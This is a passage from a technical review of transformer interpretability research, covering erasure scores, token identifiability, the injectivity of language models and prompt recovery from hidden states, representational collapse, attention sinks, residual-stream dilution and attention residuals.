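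To find the sequences that a model treats as units, Feucht and colleagues turned the drop into an erasure score. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, the score is

ψ(p,q) = [δ(q,0) + Σ w(t,i)·δ(t,i)] / (1 + 2n)

The sum runs over every position t in the sequence and over i = −1 and i = −2. The term δ(t,i) is the drop, from layer 2 to layer 10 (1 and 9 in the paper), in the probability that a probe at position t assigns to the correct token at position t + i. The weight w is 1 if that token belongs to the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. A sequence therefore scores highly if its last token becomes hard to read and its tokens become hard to read from one another, while the tokens before the sequence stay readable.

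In a sequence of two tokens, for example, the probabilities at the second token might fall by 0.8 for that token itself, 0.7 for the first token, and 0.2 for the token before the sequence. At the first token, the probabilities for the two tokens before the sequence might fall by 0.1 each. The score would then be (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1)/5 = 0.22.

The score measures more than erasure. For a three-token sequence, four of the seven terms concern tokens inside the sequence, so erasure alone can't raise the score above 4/7, or about 0.57. Yet "lower case", the highest-scoring sequence for Llama-2 in one collection of texts, has three tokens and scores 0.74. By the published formula, this is possible only if the tokens before the sequence became easier to read.

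Feucht and colleagues used the score to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into sequences, taking the highest scores first, and kept the multi-token sequences that occurred more than once. This gave about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2, of which 44.9 per cent were split words or names. It gave about 900 for Llama-3, of which only 5 per cent were split words or names. The method also missed nearly all of the articles' split words, finding about 1.6 per cent of them for Llama-2 and 0.1 per cent for Llama-3.

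Llama-3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama-2's, so it has fewer split words to combine, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its units are longer expressions. Some of its sequences are plausible units ("gold medalists"), but others are not ("its population was"), and there is no list of a model's true units to check them against. The average drop at the last tokens of words and names is clear, but the score does not reliably detect individual words and names.

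### How much of a token remains, and whether a probe can identify it

A small share of a hidden state can be enough to identify a token. In BERT-base, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured both. For the share, they calculated how sensitive each hidden state was to a small change in each input token, and divided the sensitivity to the position's own token by the total over all tokens:

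| Hidden state after | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| Layer 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| Layer 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

To identify the tokens, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from hidden states back to embeddings and picked the closest embedding in the same sentence. At the last layer, this gave the correct token 93 per cent of the time, so it often worked even when another token had a larger share. The task was fairly easy because the candidates were the tokens of one sentence (58 on average), not the whole vocabulary.

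A map trained on BERT's first layer identified fewer than 70 per cent of the tokens in the last two layers. BERT therefore represents a token in different forms at different depths, and a probe trained on one form can miss information stored in another. The probes for Llama avoid this problem because each layer has its own, but they would have a similar problem if the form differed between positions.

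BERT's training also rewards keeping its tokens readable, since part of the task is to reproduce the token at a position. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three six-layer models on the same text to see how much the training task matters. One predicted the next token, as GPT-style models do, another filled in masked tokens, as BERT does, and the third was the encoder of a translation model.

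They estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the token at its position, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This is hard to calculate for vectors with 512 entries. Voita and colleagues therefore took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted their hidden states into 10,000 clusters, and used the cluster C in place of the vector:

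I(T; C) = H(T) − H(T | C)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about token T, and H(T | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the cluster is known. If each cluster contained only one kind of token, H(T | C) would be zero and the mutual information would reach its maximum, H(T).

In the next-token model, mutual information with the current token fell from layer to layer, while mutual information with the next token rose. Information about the current token fell much less in the translation encoder. In the masked-token model, it fell at first and then rose again in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues think the model rebuilds the token from information at other positions, so information about a token could decrease at its own position while remaining at others. But the information could also have stayed at the same position, in a form that the clusters didn't capture in the middle layers. Brunner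 and colleagues didn't see this recovery in BERT, where fewer tokens were identifiable in the later layers.

Voita and colleagues warn that such estimates are difficult, so they checked theirs with a different method. For each of 100 words, they took 1,000 hidden states of the word and 9,000 of similar words (such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is"), and counted how many of a hidden state's closest neighbours belonged to the same word. The curves for the three models looked much the same.

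Both methods ignore fine differences between vectors. If every exact vector belonged to only one token, H(T | vector) would be zero at each layer and the mutual information couldn't fall. The decline in the next-token model therefore shows that tokens became harder to identify from the rough location of the hidden state, but it doesn't show that they became unrecoverable.

### Why different prompts almost never share a hidden state

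*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, October 2025) proves that tokens remain recoverable in standard GPT-style models. Any two different prompts almost certainly lead to different hidden states at their last positions, a property called injectivity. The proof treats the hidden state as a function of the model's weights and has five steps.

1. Every part of the model is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that near any point it equals a power series. This holds for the embeddings, attention with softmax, LayerNorm and smooth activation functions. Combinations of such functions are real-analytic too, so the whole model is.

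2. Take two different prompts, s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the last position's final hidden state when the weights are θ. The squared distance D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖² is also real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve has no area.

3. D isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights for which the two hidden states differ. If the prompts differ in the last token, it is enough to switch off the layers, so that the hidden state is just the embedding. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first token that differs to the last position.

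4. Developers draw a model's initial weights at random from a continuous distribution, and the chance of hitting a set without volume is zero. The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, so the chance that any pair of them collides is also zero.

5. A training step changes the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. This can stretch and bend a region of possible weights, but it can't compress a region with volume into a set without any. The chance of a collision therefore stays at zero after any finite number of steps.

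The second step is the main one, and an example with one weight shows why it requires smoothness. The function θ² − θ is zero only at 0 and 1, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting either value. ReLU(θ) isn't analytic, and it is zero for every negative θ, which a random draw can easily produce. The formal proof therefore doesn't cover models with ReLU activations, though most current models use smooth ones. One can also build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

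Nikolaou and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026. The published replies mostly accept the proof and extend it or limit its reach. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proves a version for the hidden states at every layer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the model's output probabilities. Under that extension, a model's probabilities for the word after "is in the city of" determine the whole prompt, including its first word.

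### How erasure and injectivity fit together

Injectivity requires only that no two prompts share a vector. A linear probe requires much more, because one boundary must separate the hidden states of thousands of prompts that contain "ary" from those of prompts that don't. If the vectors for "Calgary" and "January" have nothing in common that other words' vectors lack, the probe fails, even though each vector still identifies its word and therefore the word's fragments. So Feucht and colleagues' results and the theorem can both be correct.

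Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing. This is true if "missing" means unrecoverable, but it is little evidence of what a model has learned, since the theorem also applies before training, when the weights are random and the predictions are useless. Voita and colleagues point to earlier work in which a probe identified words better from an untrained LSTM (an older type of network) than from a trained one. They suggest that training makes a network discard information about its input.

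### Searching for collisions and recovering the text

To test the theorem on trained models, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. This gave over 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B, again without a collision.

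The second test is less demanding than it sounds. Judging by the number of pairs, it appears to compare each prompt's continuations only with one another, so the two sequences in a pair differ only in the last token. That difference is the easiest to preserve at the last position, because the hidden state there starts from the last token's embedding. The hard case is preserving the difference between two long prompts that differ in a single early token, and neither search concentrates on such pairs.

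Nikolaou and colleagues also introduced an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states at one layer. The hidden state at position 1 depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that hidden state. It then repeats this at each later position in order. For T tokens and a vocabulary of V entries, this takes at most T × V attempts. A ten-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 128,000 vocabulary entries, would need at most about 1.3 million attempts.

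In practice SIPIT needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to choose promising candidates. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 20-token prompts without an error and took 28 seconds on average, compared with over an hour when it tried candidates in random order. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits.

SIPIT needs the hidden states at all positions. When it reaches "Wars", it has already recovered "Star" from the previous position, so it only has to identify "Wars". Its success is good evidence that someone who has the model and the preceding text can recover a token from the hidden state at that token's own position, but it isn't evidence that "Star" can be recovered from the hidden state at "Wars".

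Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work the problem of recovering a prompt from only its last hidden state. Trying every prompt would work in principle, but there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token prompts in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which also uses all positions, likewise distinguishes between the existence of a single correct answer, which injectivity guarantees, and the difficulty of computing it. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) calls a model invertible only if someone can find an inverse in practice. By that stricter standard, nobody has yet shown that the last hidden state alone is invertible.

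### Finite precision and near-collisions

The proof assumes real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers store each entry of a hidden state with limited precision, often 16 bits. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits per entry it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary takes about 17 bits. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible hidden states, so some prompts must share their last hidden state whatever the weights are. The theorem therefore can't hold literally for every prompt in a long context window. Most of these prompts are random strings, so this doesn't mean that two real documents share one. The next section covers the separate problem of real prompts collapsing under finite precision. This limit doesn't apply to the hidden states of all positions together, because their number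 grows with the prompt.

Rounding also undermines the proof's step about training. As von Strauss points out, weights in a computer can take only finitely many values, so the argument about regions with volume no longer applies. The proof also doesn't cover gradient clipping, which is common. These gaps mean the proof can't rule out that training causes collisions, but they don't show that it does.

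How much rounding a model tolerates depends on the smallest distance between its hidden states. If two vectors are a distance m apart, they can't become equal as long as each moves by less than m/2. Rounding the entries to multiples of a step size δ moves each entry by at most δ/2, and a vector with d entries by at most √d·δ/2. Rounding is therefore safe if

δ < m/√d

With 4,096 entries, √d is 64. If the smallest distance is 0.64, any step below 0.01 is safe.

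Von Strauss took prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts and ran them through Llama-3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. There were no collisions at 16 bits or after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the later layers. This was partly because the rounding method set the step size for a whole layer by its largest entry, so a few very large entries made the steps coarse for all the others. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights and left the hidden states at a finer resolution.

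Two hidden states can also be so close that separating them is impractical. Von Strauss found that at 16 bits, pairs within 0.01 of each other occurred only in the early layers. With 4-bit hidden states, such pairs occurred throughout the network and became much more common in its last third.

Von Strauss also divided the distance between two hidden states by the number of positions at which the prompts differ, and found smaller values for longer prompts. Von Strauss took this to mean that changing a token has less effect in a long prompt. But two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so the divisor grows with length even if the distance stays the same. Testing this interpretation would require pairs of long prompts that differ in only a few tokens.

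Noise experiments suggest that the hidden states of most prompts differ by much more than rounding error. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, added random noise to hidden states from the middle of a model and checked whether an attacker who knew the type of noise could pick out the right prompt from a large set. None of 1,536 noise settings both hid the prompt moderately well and left the model's predictions moderately intact. However, choosing among known candidates is much easier than reconstructing a prompt. Bell also wrongly describes SIPIT as working from a single hidden state.

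### Testing whether the model uses a token

To show that a token is unused, one has to change the hidden state and check whether this affects later computations. Neither a collision search nor a probe can show this.

Voita and colleagues did this for whole hidden states. They stopped the other tokens in a sentence from attending to one token in one layer, and measured how much the others' hidden states changed. In the next-token model, rare tokens had more influence than frequent ones at every layer. The extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared when training randomly replaced 10 per cent of the input tokens, so it may have been a sign of overfitting. This test shows that other positions use information from a hidden state, but not whether that information includes the token's identity.

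Bell identified the 128 directions in which small changes to the hidden state affected the model's loss most. He then removed either those directions or all the others from the hidden state at the last position in a middle layer. He measured how much the predictions changed using the KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical. Removing the 128 directions gave a divergence of only 0.06 in Mistral-7B, while removing all the others gave between 5 and 10 in the three largest models.

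The model hardly needed the directions to which it was most sensitive. This is possible because sensitivity to small changes doesn't predict the effect of removing a direction, and removing 128 directions still leaves thousands. In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, removing the 128 directions did more damage than keeping only them. In the larger models, Bell estimated the directions from just 200 prompts and got unstable results when he split the sample. The experiment shows how to measure whether a model uses information, but to measure this for a particular token, it would have to target the directions that represent that token.

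Swapping one fragment for another wouldn't isolate the fragment's effect either. Replacing "Star" with "Clone" before "Wars" also changes the name, which could itself change the prediction. A better comparison would use two splits of the same word into the same number of tokens, such as "po" + "or" and "p" + "oor", for which the model builds nearly the same representation of the word. A researcher would take the hidden state at the last fragment in one run and patch it into the other run at a given layer. If no later prediction changed, the model wouldn't be using that hidden state's information about which fragments made up the word. Testing the copies at other positions would require patching those as well.

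Two experiments described earlier give partial answers. To answer sums such as 42 + 20 + 15, the model in Mamidanna and colleagues' experiment did not need any information about 42 that the hidden state at "20" contained after layer 15. In Yang and colleagues' tests with single characters, the words could be read from Llama's later layers, but the model mostly did not use them.

Such results apply only to the predictions that the researchers tested. A model that doesn't need the fragments of "Colosseum" to name the city may still need them if it is then asked to spell the word.

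## Averaging, collapse and dilution in deep layers

Attention heads compute weighted averages, which tend to make vectors more alike, and a deep model repeats this dozens of times. The hidden states at different positions in a prompt can become nearly the same (averaging), and different prompts can produce nearly the same final hidden state (collapse). At a single position, an early layer's output can become a small part of the residual stream as the stream grows with depth (dilution).

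### Averaging in pure attention

Suppose two positions hold the numbers 0 and 1, and each layer replaces each number with 60 per cent of itself plus 40 per cent of the other. The positions hold 0.4 and 0.6 after one layer and 0.48 and 0.52 after two, so the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size with each layer.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that attention without residual connections or MLPs can converge much faster than this. Let R be the distance between a prompt's hidden states and the closest set of hidden states in which every position has the same vector. For a layer with one head,

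R after the layer ≤ c · (R before the layer)³

where c depends on the size of the weights. If c is 1 and R starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. Convergence speeds up because attention scores depend on the vectors. Once the vectors are similar, every position attends to the others in nearly the same proportions and receives nearly the same average. The proof guarantees this only if the weights and the initial R are small enough, but in the experiments the hidden states also converged outside that range.

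Dong and colleagues extend the result to several heads by writing the output as a sum over paths, each of which passes through one head per layer. Every path converges separately, so adding heads doesn't prevent convergence. A residual connection lets a path skip a layer. One path skips every layer and delivers the original embedding unchanged, and others pass through only a few heads, so they involve little averaging.

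This shows that convergence isn't inevitable, but trained models may still converge. The formal result is only that some weights keep the positions as far apart as they were at the start, and the example in the proof sets all value weights to zero, which switches attention off. MLPs can slow convergence by stretching small differences between positions. According to the paper, layer normalization doesn't prevent convergence because it only shifts and rescales.

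Dong and colleagues also ran BERT, ALBERT and XLNet on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the residual connections, the hidden states in each model quickly became alike across tokens. Keeping the MLPs didn't seem to help, but without residual connections the MLPs receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

In a final experiment, Dong and colleagues isolated single paths in small models. On a memorization task, paths through one head reached an accuracy above 0.8, while long paths did little better than guessing. They conclude that transformers behave like ensembles of shallow networks. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with two-step questions, where the second step needs the result of the first. The experiment used random samples of paths, which could easily miss a few important long ones. The memorization model has six layers with two heads each, so only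 12 paths go through exactly one head, but 240 go through exactly four.

### Tokens as particles that cluster

Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet developed a theory of how token vectors come together. They scale each vector to length 1, so that the tokens are points on a sphere, and treat the layers as steps in time. At each step, attention moves every point towards a weighted average of the others, with the most weight on the closest. In this model, all points eventually end up in the same place. If attention is sharp, they should quickly form a few clusters, which then merge much more slowly.

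The proof assumes that the query, key and value matrices are identity matrices, so attention can only pull points together. In a trained model, the value matrix can also push them apart. *Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?*, a 2026 forum post, tested the theory on four GPT-2 models, BERT and two ALBERT models, using prompts that included prose, code and mathematical notation. It mainly measured the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

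Clusters formed in every model and usually lasted for several layers. In GPT-2 small, the share of close pairs reached 87 to 97 per cent on long prompts, whereas in ALBERT-xlarge it stayed below about 30 per cent even after 48 layers. Two of the theory's predictions failed. The first was that an "energy" would rise at every step as the points moved closer together, but it fell at some layers in all of the models. The second was that convergence would be faster in higher dimensions, but in the one pair of models compared, ALBERT-xlarge converged more slowly than ALBERT-base, which has fewer dimensions.

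Two tokens' vectors can have a cosine above 0.9 and still be easy to tell apart. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but their second entries are opposites. A direction that all hidden states share can raise every cosine this way. GPT-2 small still makes different predictions at positions whose vectors are this similar, so later computation can use the remaining differences.

It's also unclear whether training creates the clusters. The post reports that they didn't appear in an ALBERT model with random weights, and concludes that models learn to form them. But in the same project's results for GPT-2 Large with random weights, most pairs of token vectors had a similarity above 0.9 by the fifth layer, while training kept the vectors further apart. The difference may partly depend on what counts as clustering, because tokens that all converge on one point don't form separate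 clusters.

The evidence from ALBERT and GPT-2 is weaker still. ALBERT reuses one layer, so it can run for any number of steps, but ALBERT-base was trained with 12 and converged completely only after about 20. The post leaves open whether GPT-2's attention patterns show clustering, because the causal mask could produce them without it. The tests give reasonable evidence that token vectors form groups, but they don't show that a model loses the information that distinguishes the tokens.

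### Collapse in long prompts

Consider a prompt of n ones followed by a zero. Suppose a head at the zero attends equally to every token and that its value is 1 for each one and 0 for the zero. Its output is n/(n + 1). With one more 1 in the prompt, the output is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the two prompts differ by

(n + 1)/(n + 2) − n/(n + 1) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

or about 1/n². For 10 ones the difference is 0.0076, and for 100 ones it is only 0.0001.

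With unlimited precision the difference never reaches zero, which is consistent with injectivity. But many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 1/256 between 0.5 and 1. The averages for 18 and 19 ones (0.947 and 0.950) both round to 243/256, so the head's output is the same for both prompts. With more than about 510 ones, the average rounds to exactly 1, as if the prompt contained no zero. Standard 32-bit numbers have much finer steps, so the difference stays larger than a step until around 4,100 ones.

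In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for complete transformers, including the residual connections and MLPs. If two prompts are identical except that one repeats the last token an extra time, the hidden states at their last positions become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. The theorem assumes that the influence of position information fades with distance. It also matters that both prompts end in the same token, because each position's residual stream starts from its own token's embedding, and different embeddings would help keep the hidden states apart.

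A head can delay this problem by attending sharply. Suppose a later token's query matches the zero better than each one, so that the zero's attention score before the softmax is higher by g. The zero's share of the attention is then

e^g / (e^g + n)

If one token's attention score is 5 higher than every other token's, it receives 94 per cent of the attention weight when there are 10 other tokens, 33 per cent when there are 300 and 1.5 per cent when there are 10,000. A trained model can produce only a limited range of scores, so no head can keep its attention concentrated on a few tokens at every prompt length.

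To see whether such problems occur in practice, Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, to copy one digit from a long string. When the string was all ones with a zero at the end, the model began to answer "one" when asked for the last digit of a string only 300 digits long. Copying a zero from the start of the string was easier. The model also did much better when the prompt included a hint that the answer wasn't necessarily a one, or when ones and zeros alternated.

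The improvement with the hint suggests that rounding hadn't made the zero unrecoverable, because the hint doesn't reveal the digit and the numerical precision was presumably the same. The model probably had a usable representation of the zero but failed to select it.

In counting tasks, Gemini's errors grew quickly with length, even when the prompt asked it to break the problem down. When summing ones, it often answered 100 when the correct number was near or above 100. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the model estimates the number instead of counting. The errors fit representational collapse, but a model that had never learned to count reliably could make the same mistakes.

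They explain the difference between the start and the end of the string by over-squashing, a term for the loss of sensitivity when information from many inputs has to pass through a bottleneck. In a decoder, information can stay at its position or move to a later one in each layer. With five tokens and three layers, the number of routes to the last position is:

| Starting position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
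|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes to position 5 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Early tokens have more routes to the last hidden state, so it can depend on them more. But routes differ in strength, and one head that attends sharply to position 4 can matter more than 15 weak routes from position 1. The mathematical result is an upper limit on how much a small change in a token can change the last hidden state. Like attention rollout, it adds up products of attention weights over all routes and treats the attention scores as fixed. A low limit therefore shows that the values carry little from a token, but they may still carry little when the limit is high.

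### Why models attend to the first token

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. In many models, heads then attend mostly to the first token, usually a special start-of-text token, which is called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the sink's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a value vector of length 0.1 and the other 0.1 to vectors of length 1, its output has length at most 0.9·0.1 + 0.1·1 = 0.19, so the head contributes little.

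In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn attention sinks because sinks limit mixing between tokens. The more attention goes to the first token, the less is left for the others. If a sink reduces the other tokens' attention weights tenfold, the product of the weights along a route with three moves between positions falls by a factor of 1,000.

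They connect this to both kinds of convergence described above. Averaging makes all positions in a prompt alike as depth increases, while representational collapse makes the last two positions alike as a prompt with a repeated last token gets longer. Because of the causal mask, the second-to-last hidden state is identical to the final hidden state of the prompt with one fewer repetition, so comparing the last two positions is the same as comparing the final states of the two prompts, as the 2024 theorem does. If every position lies within Δ/2 of the average, the last two are at most Δ apart. The first kind of convergence therefore implies the second, but not the reverse.

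To test their argument, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the hidden states changed at other positions. When they removed the start-of-text token, the change spread much further and attention became more even. But Gemma normally receives this token, so removing it could disrupt the model in other ways.

If the argument is right, sinks should also be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, because both are more prone to mixing information between tokens too much. Barbero and colleagues found this pattern in the Llama 3.1 family and in small models they trained themselves. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 80 per cent of the heads form strong sinks.

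Head specialization is a simpler explanation that could account for much of the same pattern. One head in Gemma's first layer attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start of the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest. A head this specialized must write almost nothing most of the time, whether or not the model is in danger of mixing too much. Larger models may simply have more specialized heads. The Gemma experiment shows that sinks reduce mixing, but not that training produces them for this reason.

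### Early outputs in a growing stream

Dilution can happen at a single position, without any averaging over tokens. In GPT-2 XL, hidden states grow by an average of about 4.5 per cent per layer between roughly layers 5 and 41. At that rate, the stream becomes

1.045⁴⁰ ≈ 5.8

times as long over 40 layers. If no later layer reinforces or removes it, a vector that made up the entire stream at the start is then only 17 per cent as long as the stream. A vector that began at a tenth of the stream's length ends up at 1.7 per cent.

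Each block receives a normalized copy of the stream, so the early vector arrives at 17 per cent of its original strength. This scaling alone doesn't remove any information, because a head or a linear probe could compensate with weights 5.8 times as large in the relevant direction.

Overlap with later outputs is a bigger problem. If the early vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to everything added since, the added part is about 5.7 long. If the direction a head reads is slightly off from the early vector's and has a cosine of 0.1 with the added part, the later outputs contribute about 0.57 to the result, more than half as much as the early vector. The same error would matter much less near the start of the network.

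The stream may grow because overwriting old information is easier than deleting it. Normalization hides the stream's actual length, so a layer can't easily write the exact negative of an old vector, but adding a larger new vector doesn't require that precision. In GPT-2 XL, the combined value and output weights of the attention heads grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, so the growth is at least partly built into the weights. Deletion is still possible, since some heads in GELU-4L erase an earlier output. The growth also varies between models, and in some EleutherAI models the stream gets shorter over some layers.

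### Giving deep layers the original token

If dilution makes the original token hard to use, deep layers should benefit from direct access to it. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* They computed each position's value vector from its token's embedding instead of its hidden state, but left the queries and keys unchanged. Context could still affect where the heads attended, but the heads copied information only from the original tokens.

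The table compares several versions of a 12-layer model with 135 million parameters, each trained with the same amount of computation. It gives their loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. "Scaled" means the model also learned how strongly to weight the value vectors.

| Value vectors | Layers changed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| From the hidden state (standard) | none | 0.854 |
| From the hidden state, scaled | last 4 | 0.858 |
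| Copied from the first layer | all 12 | 0.872 |
| Copied from the first layer | last 4 | 0.849 |
| From the embedding, scaled | last 4 | 0.845 |
| From both the embedding and the hidden state, scaled | last 4 | 0.845 |

The model performed worse when every layer used the first layer's value vectors, which contain no context, but better when only the last third of layers did. Adding context back to the embedding-based values did not improve performance further, and the learned scales gave most of the weight to the embedding.

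He and colleagues then replaced the calculation with a table that stores a value vector for every vocabulary entry in each of these layers. In a model with 780 million parameters, this lowered the loss from 0.722 to 0.714 and raised the average score on 21 benchmarks from 0.260 to 0.272. Calculating the values from the embedding also lowered the loss, to 0.719, but left the average score almost unchanged at 0.259. The table therefore did more than provide access to the original token. It adds many parameters and needs less computation per token, so the model could train on more text within the same budget. The extra text can't fully explain the improvement, because the model with the table still did better on 16 of the 21 benchmarks when both models trained on 100 billion tokens.

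This result need not conflict with the evidence on names and facts. With the change, deep heads that read the last position of "Colosseum" can copy only its last fragment, not the word that earlier layers built there. But He and colleagues trained these models from scratch with the change, so the earlier layers could learn to move the combined information before the last third of the layers. The experiment shows that a model can work without context in its deep value vectors if the rest of the model adapts. Testing whether existing models use that context would require replacing the value vectors in a trained standard model without retraining it.

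### Attention over earlier layers

Attention residuals give each layer access to the outputs of all earlier layers, as well as to the embedding. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI replaced the residual stream's plain sum with a weighted average:

input to layer l = Σ α(i,l)·v(i)

Here v(0) is the embedding and v(i) is the output of an earlier layer, where each attention or MLP block counts as one layer. The model computes the weights α(i,l) by taking the dot product of a learned vector for layer l with a normalized copy of each v(i), then applying softmax. The weights therefore depend on the text. If the dot product is 2 for the embedding and 0 for each of two other outputs, the embedding gets 79 per cent of the weight.

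All this happens within one position. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the method doesn't address where attention goes along the sequence, so it doesn't directly fix averaging over tokens or attention sinks.

Keeping every layer's output takes a lot of memory in large-scale training, so the Kimi Team also tested a version that divides the layers into about eight blocks. It adds up the outputs within each block as usual, then applies the weighted average to the block totals and the embedding. Growth therefore restarts in each block.

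The team trained models of five sizes. In the smallest, with 194 million active parameters, the loss was 1.931 with ordinary residual connections, 1.909 with blocks and 1.899 with access to every output. In the largest, with 528 million, the losses were 1.719, 1.693 and 1.692. The team estimated from fitted curves that an ordinary model would need 1.25 times as much computation to match the block version.

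They also trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The block version scored at least as high as the ordinary one on all 15 benchmarks. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the score rose from 36.9 to 44.4 per cent. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, it rose only from 73.5 to 74.6.

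Moonshot has since adopted the method in Kimi K3, as Raschka describes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses the block version, with four ordinary layers (attention plus MLP) in each block. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) extends the design by computing several independent sets of weights, so different parts of the vector can draw on different depths. The Kimi Team had tried this with the block version at one model size, and the loss was slightly higher than with a single set (1.752 against 1.746).

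The Kimi Team argues that ordinary residual connections bury early information, which later layers can't selectively recover. Its comparisons at one model size give some support to this:

| What each layer receives | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 1.766 |
| The embedding and the 8 most recent outputs, weighted by attention | 1.764 |
| All earlier outputs, with fixed weights (DenseFormer, an earlier method) | 1.767 |
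| All earlier outputs, with learned weights that don't depend on the text | 1.749 |
| All earlier outputs, weighted by attention | 1.737 |

Access to only the embedding and recent outputs gave almost no improvement, so more distant outputs seem to matter. The team's own version with weights that don't depend on the text achieved 0.017 of the full gain of 0.029, so much of the benefit seems to come from a better fixed combination of layers. The team nevertheless takes DenseFormer's result as evidence that the weights must depend on the text.

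The models learned to give most weight in each layer to the output just before it, but the embedding keeps a noticeable share throughout, especially in the inputs to attention blocks. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that deep attention layers can make good use of the original token.

Even so, a lower loss doesn't show how much information a standard model loses. Attention residuals also make gradients more even across layers, which could improve training whether or not early information was hard to read. A standard model can also learn to preserve what it needs, for example by writing it again in later layers. A more direct test would be to train the same kind of probe on deep hidden states from both models and compare how well the probes recover early tokens. Patching could then show whether later layers use that information.

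## Which layers do the combining

Every layer of a transformer has an attention block, so any layer can bring in information from other positions. There are three ways to test whether some layers do more of this than others:

- Attribution: does much of what shapes a hidden state at this layer come from other positions?
- Disruption: does the output get worse if one corrupts the other positions' hidden states from this layer on?
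- Deletion: does the output get worse if one removes the layer?

These tests can disagree. Imagine a four-layer model that reads two tokens and predicts the next one. In layer 1, the MLP converts each embedding into a form that later layers can read. A head in layer 2 copies the first token's vector to the second position, and a head in layer 3 copies it again. In layer 4, the MLP works out the prediction from both tokens. If one good copy is enough, the tests give these results:

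| Layer | Content from the other position | Prediction if noise replaces the first token's vector before this layer | Prediction without this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | yes | wrong | correct |
| 3 | yes | correct | correct |
| 4 | none | correct | wrong |

Attribution identifies layers 2 and 3. Disruption shows that the model needs the first position only until layer 2 has read it. Deletion identifies layers 1 and 4, which move nothing between positions, and misses layers 2 and 3 because either can compensate when the other is deleted. Layer 4 does combine the two tokens, but attribution and disruption miss this because they detect only information that moves between positions.

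### How much comes from other positions

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes by Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers. For each mistake, they identified the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. They then used AttnLRP, the relevance propagation method described earlier, to trace the difference between the two tokens' logits back through the layers. At each layer, they divided the relevance of the last position's hidden state into a part from the first token, a part from other tokens, and a remainder they call self bias.

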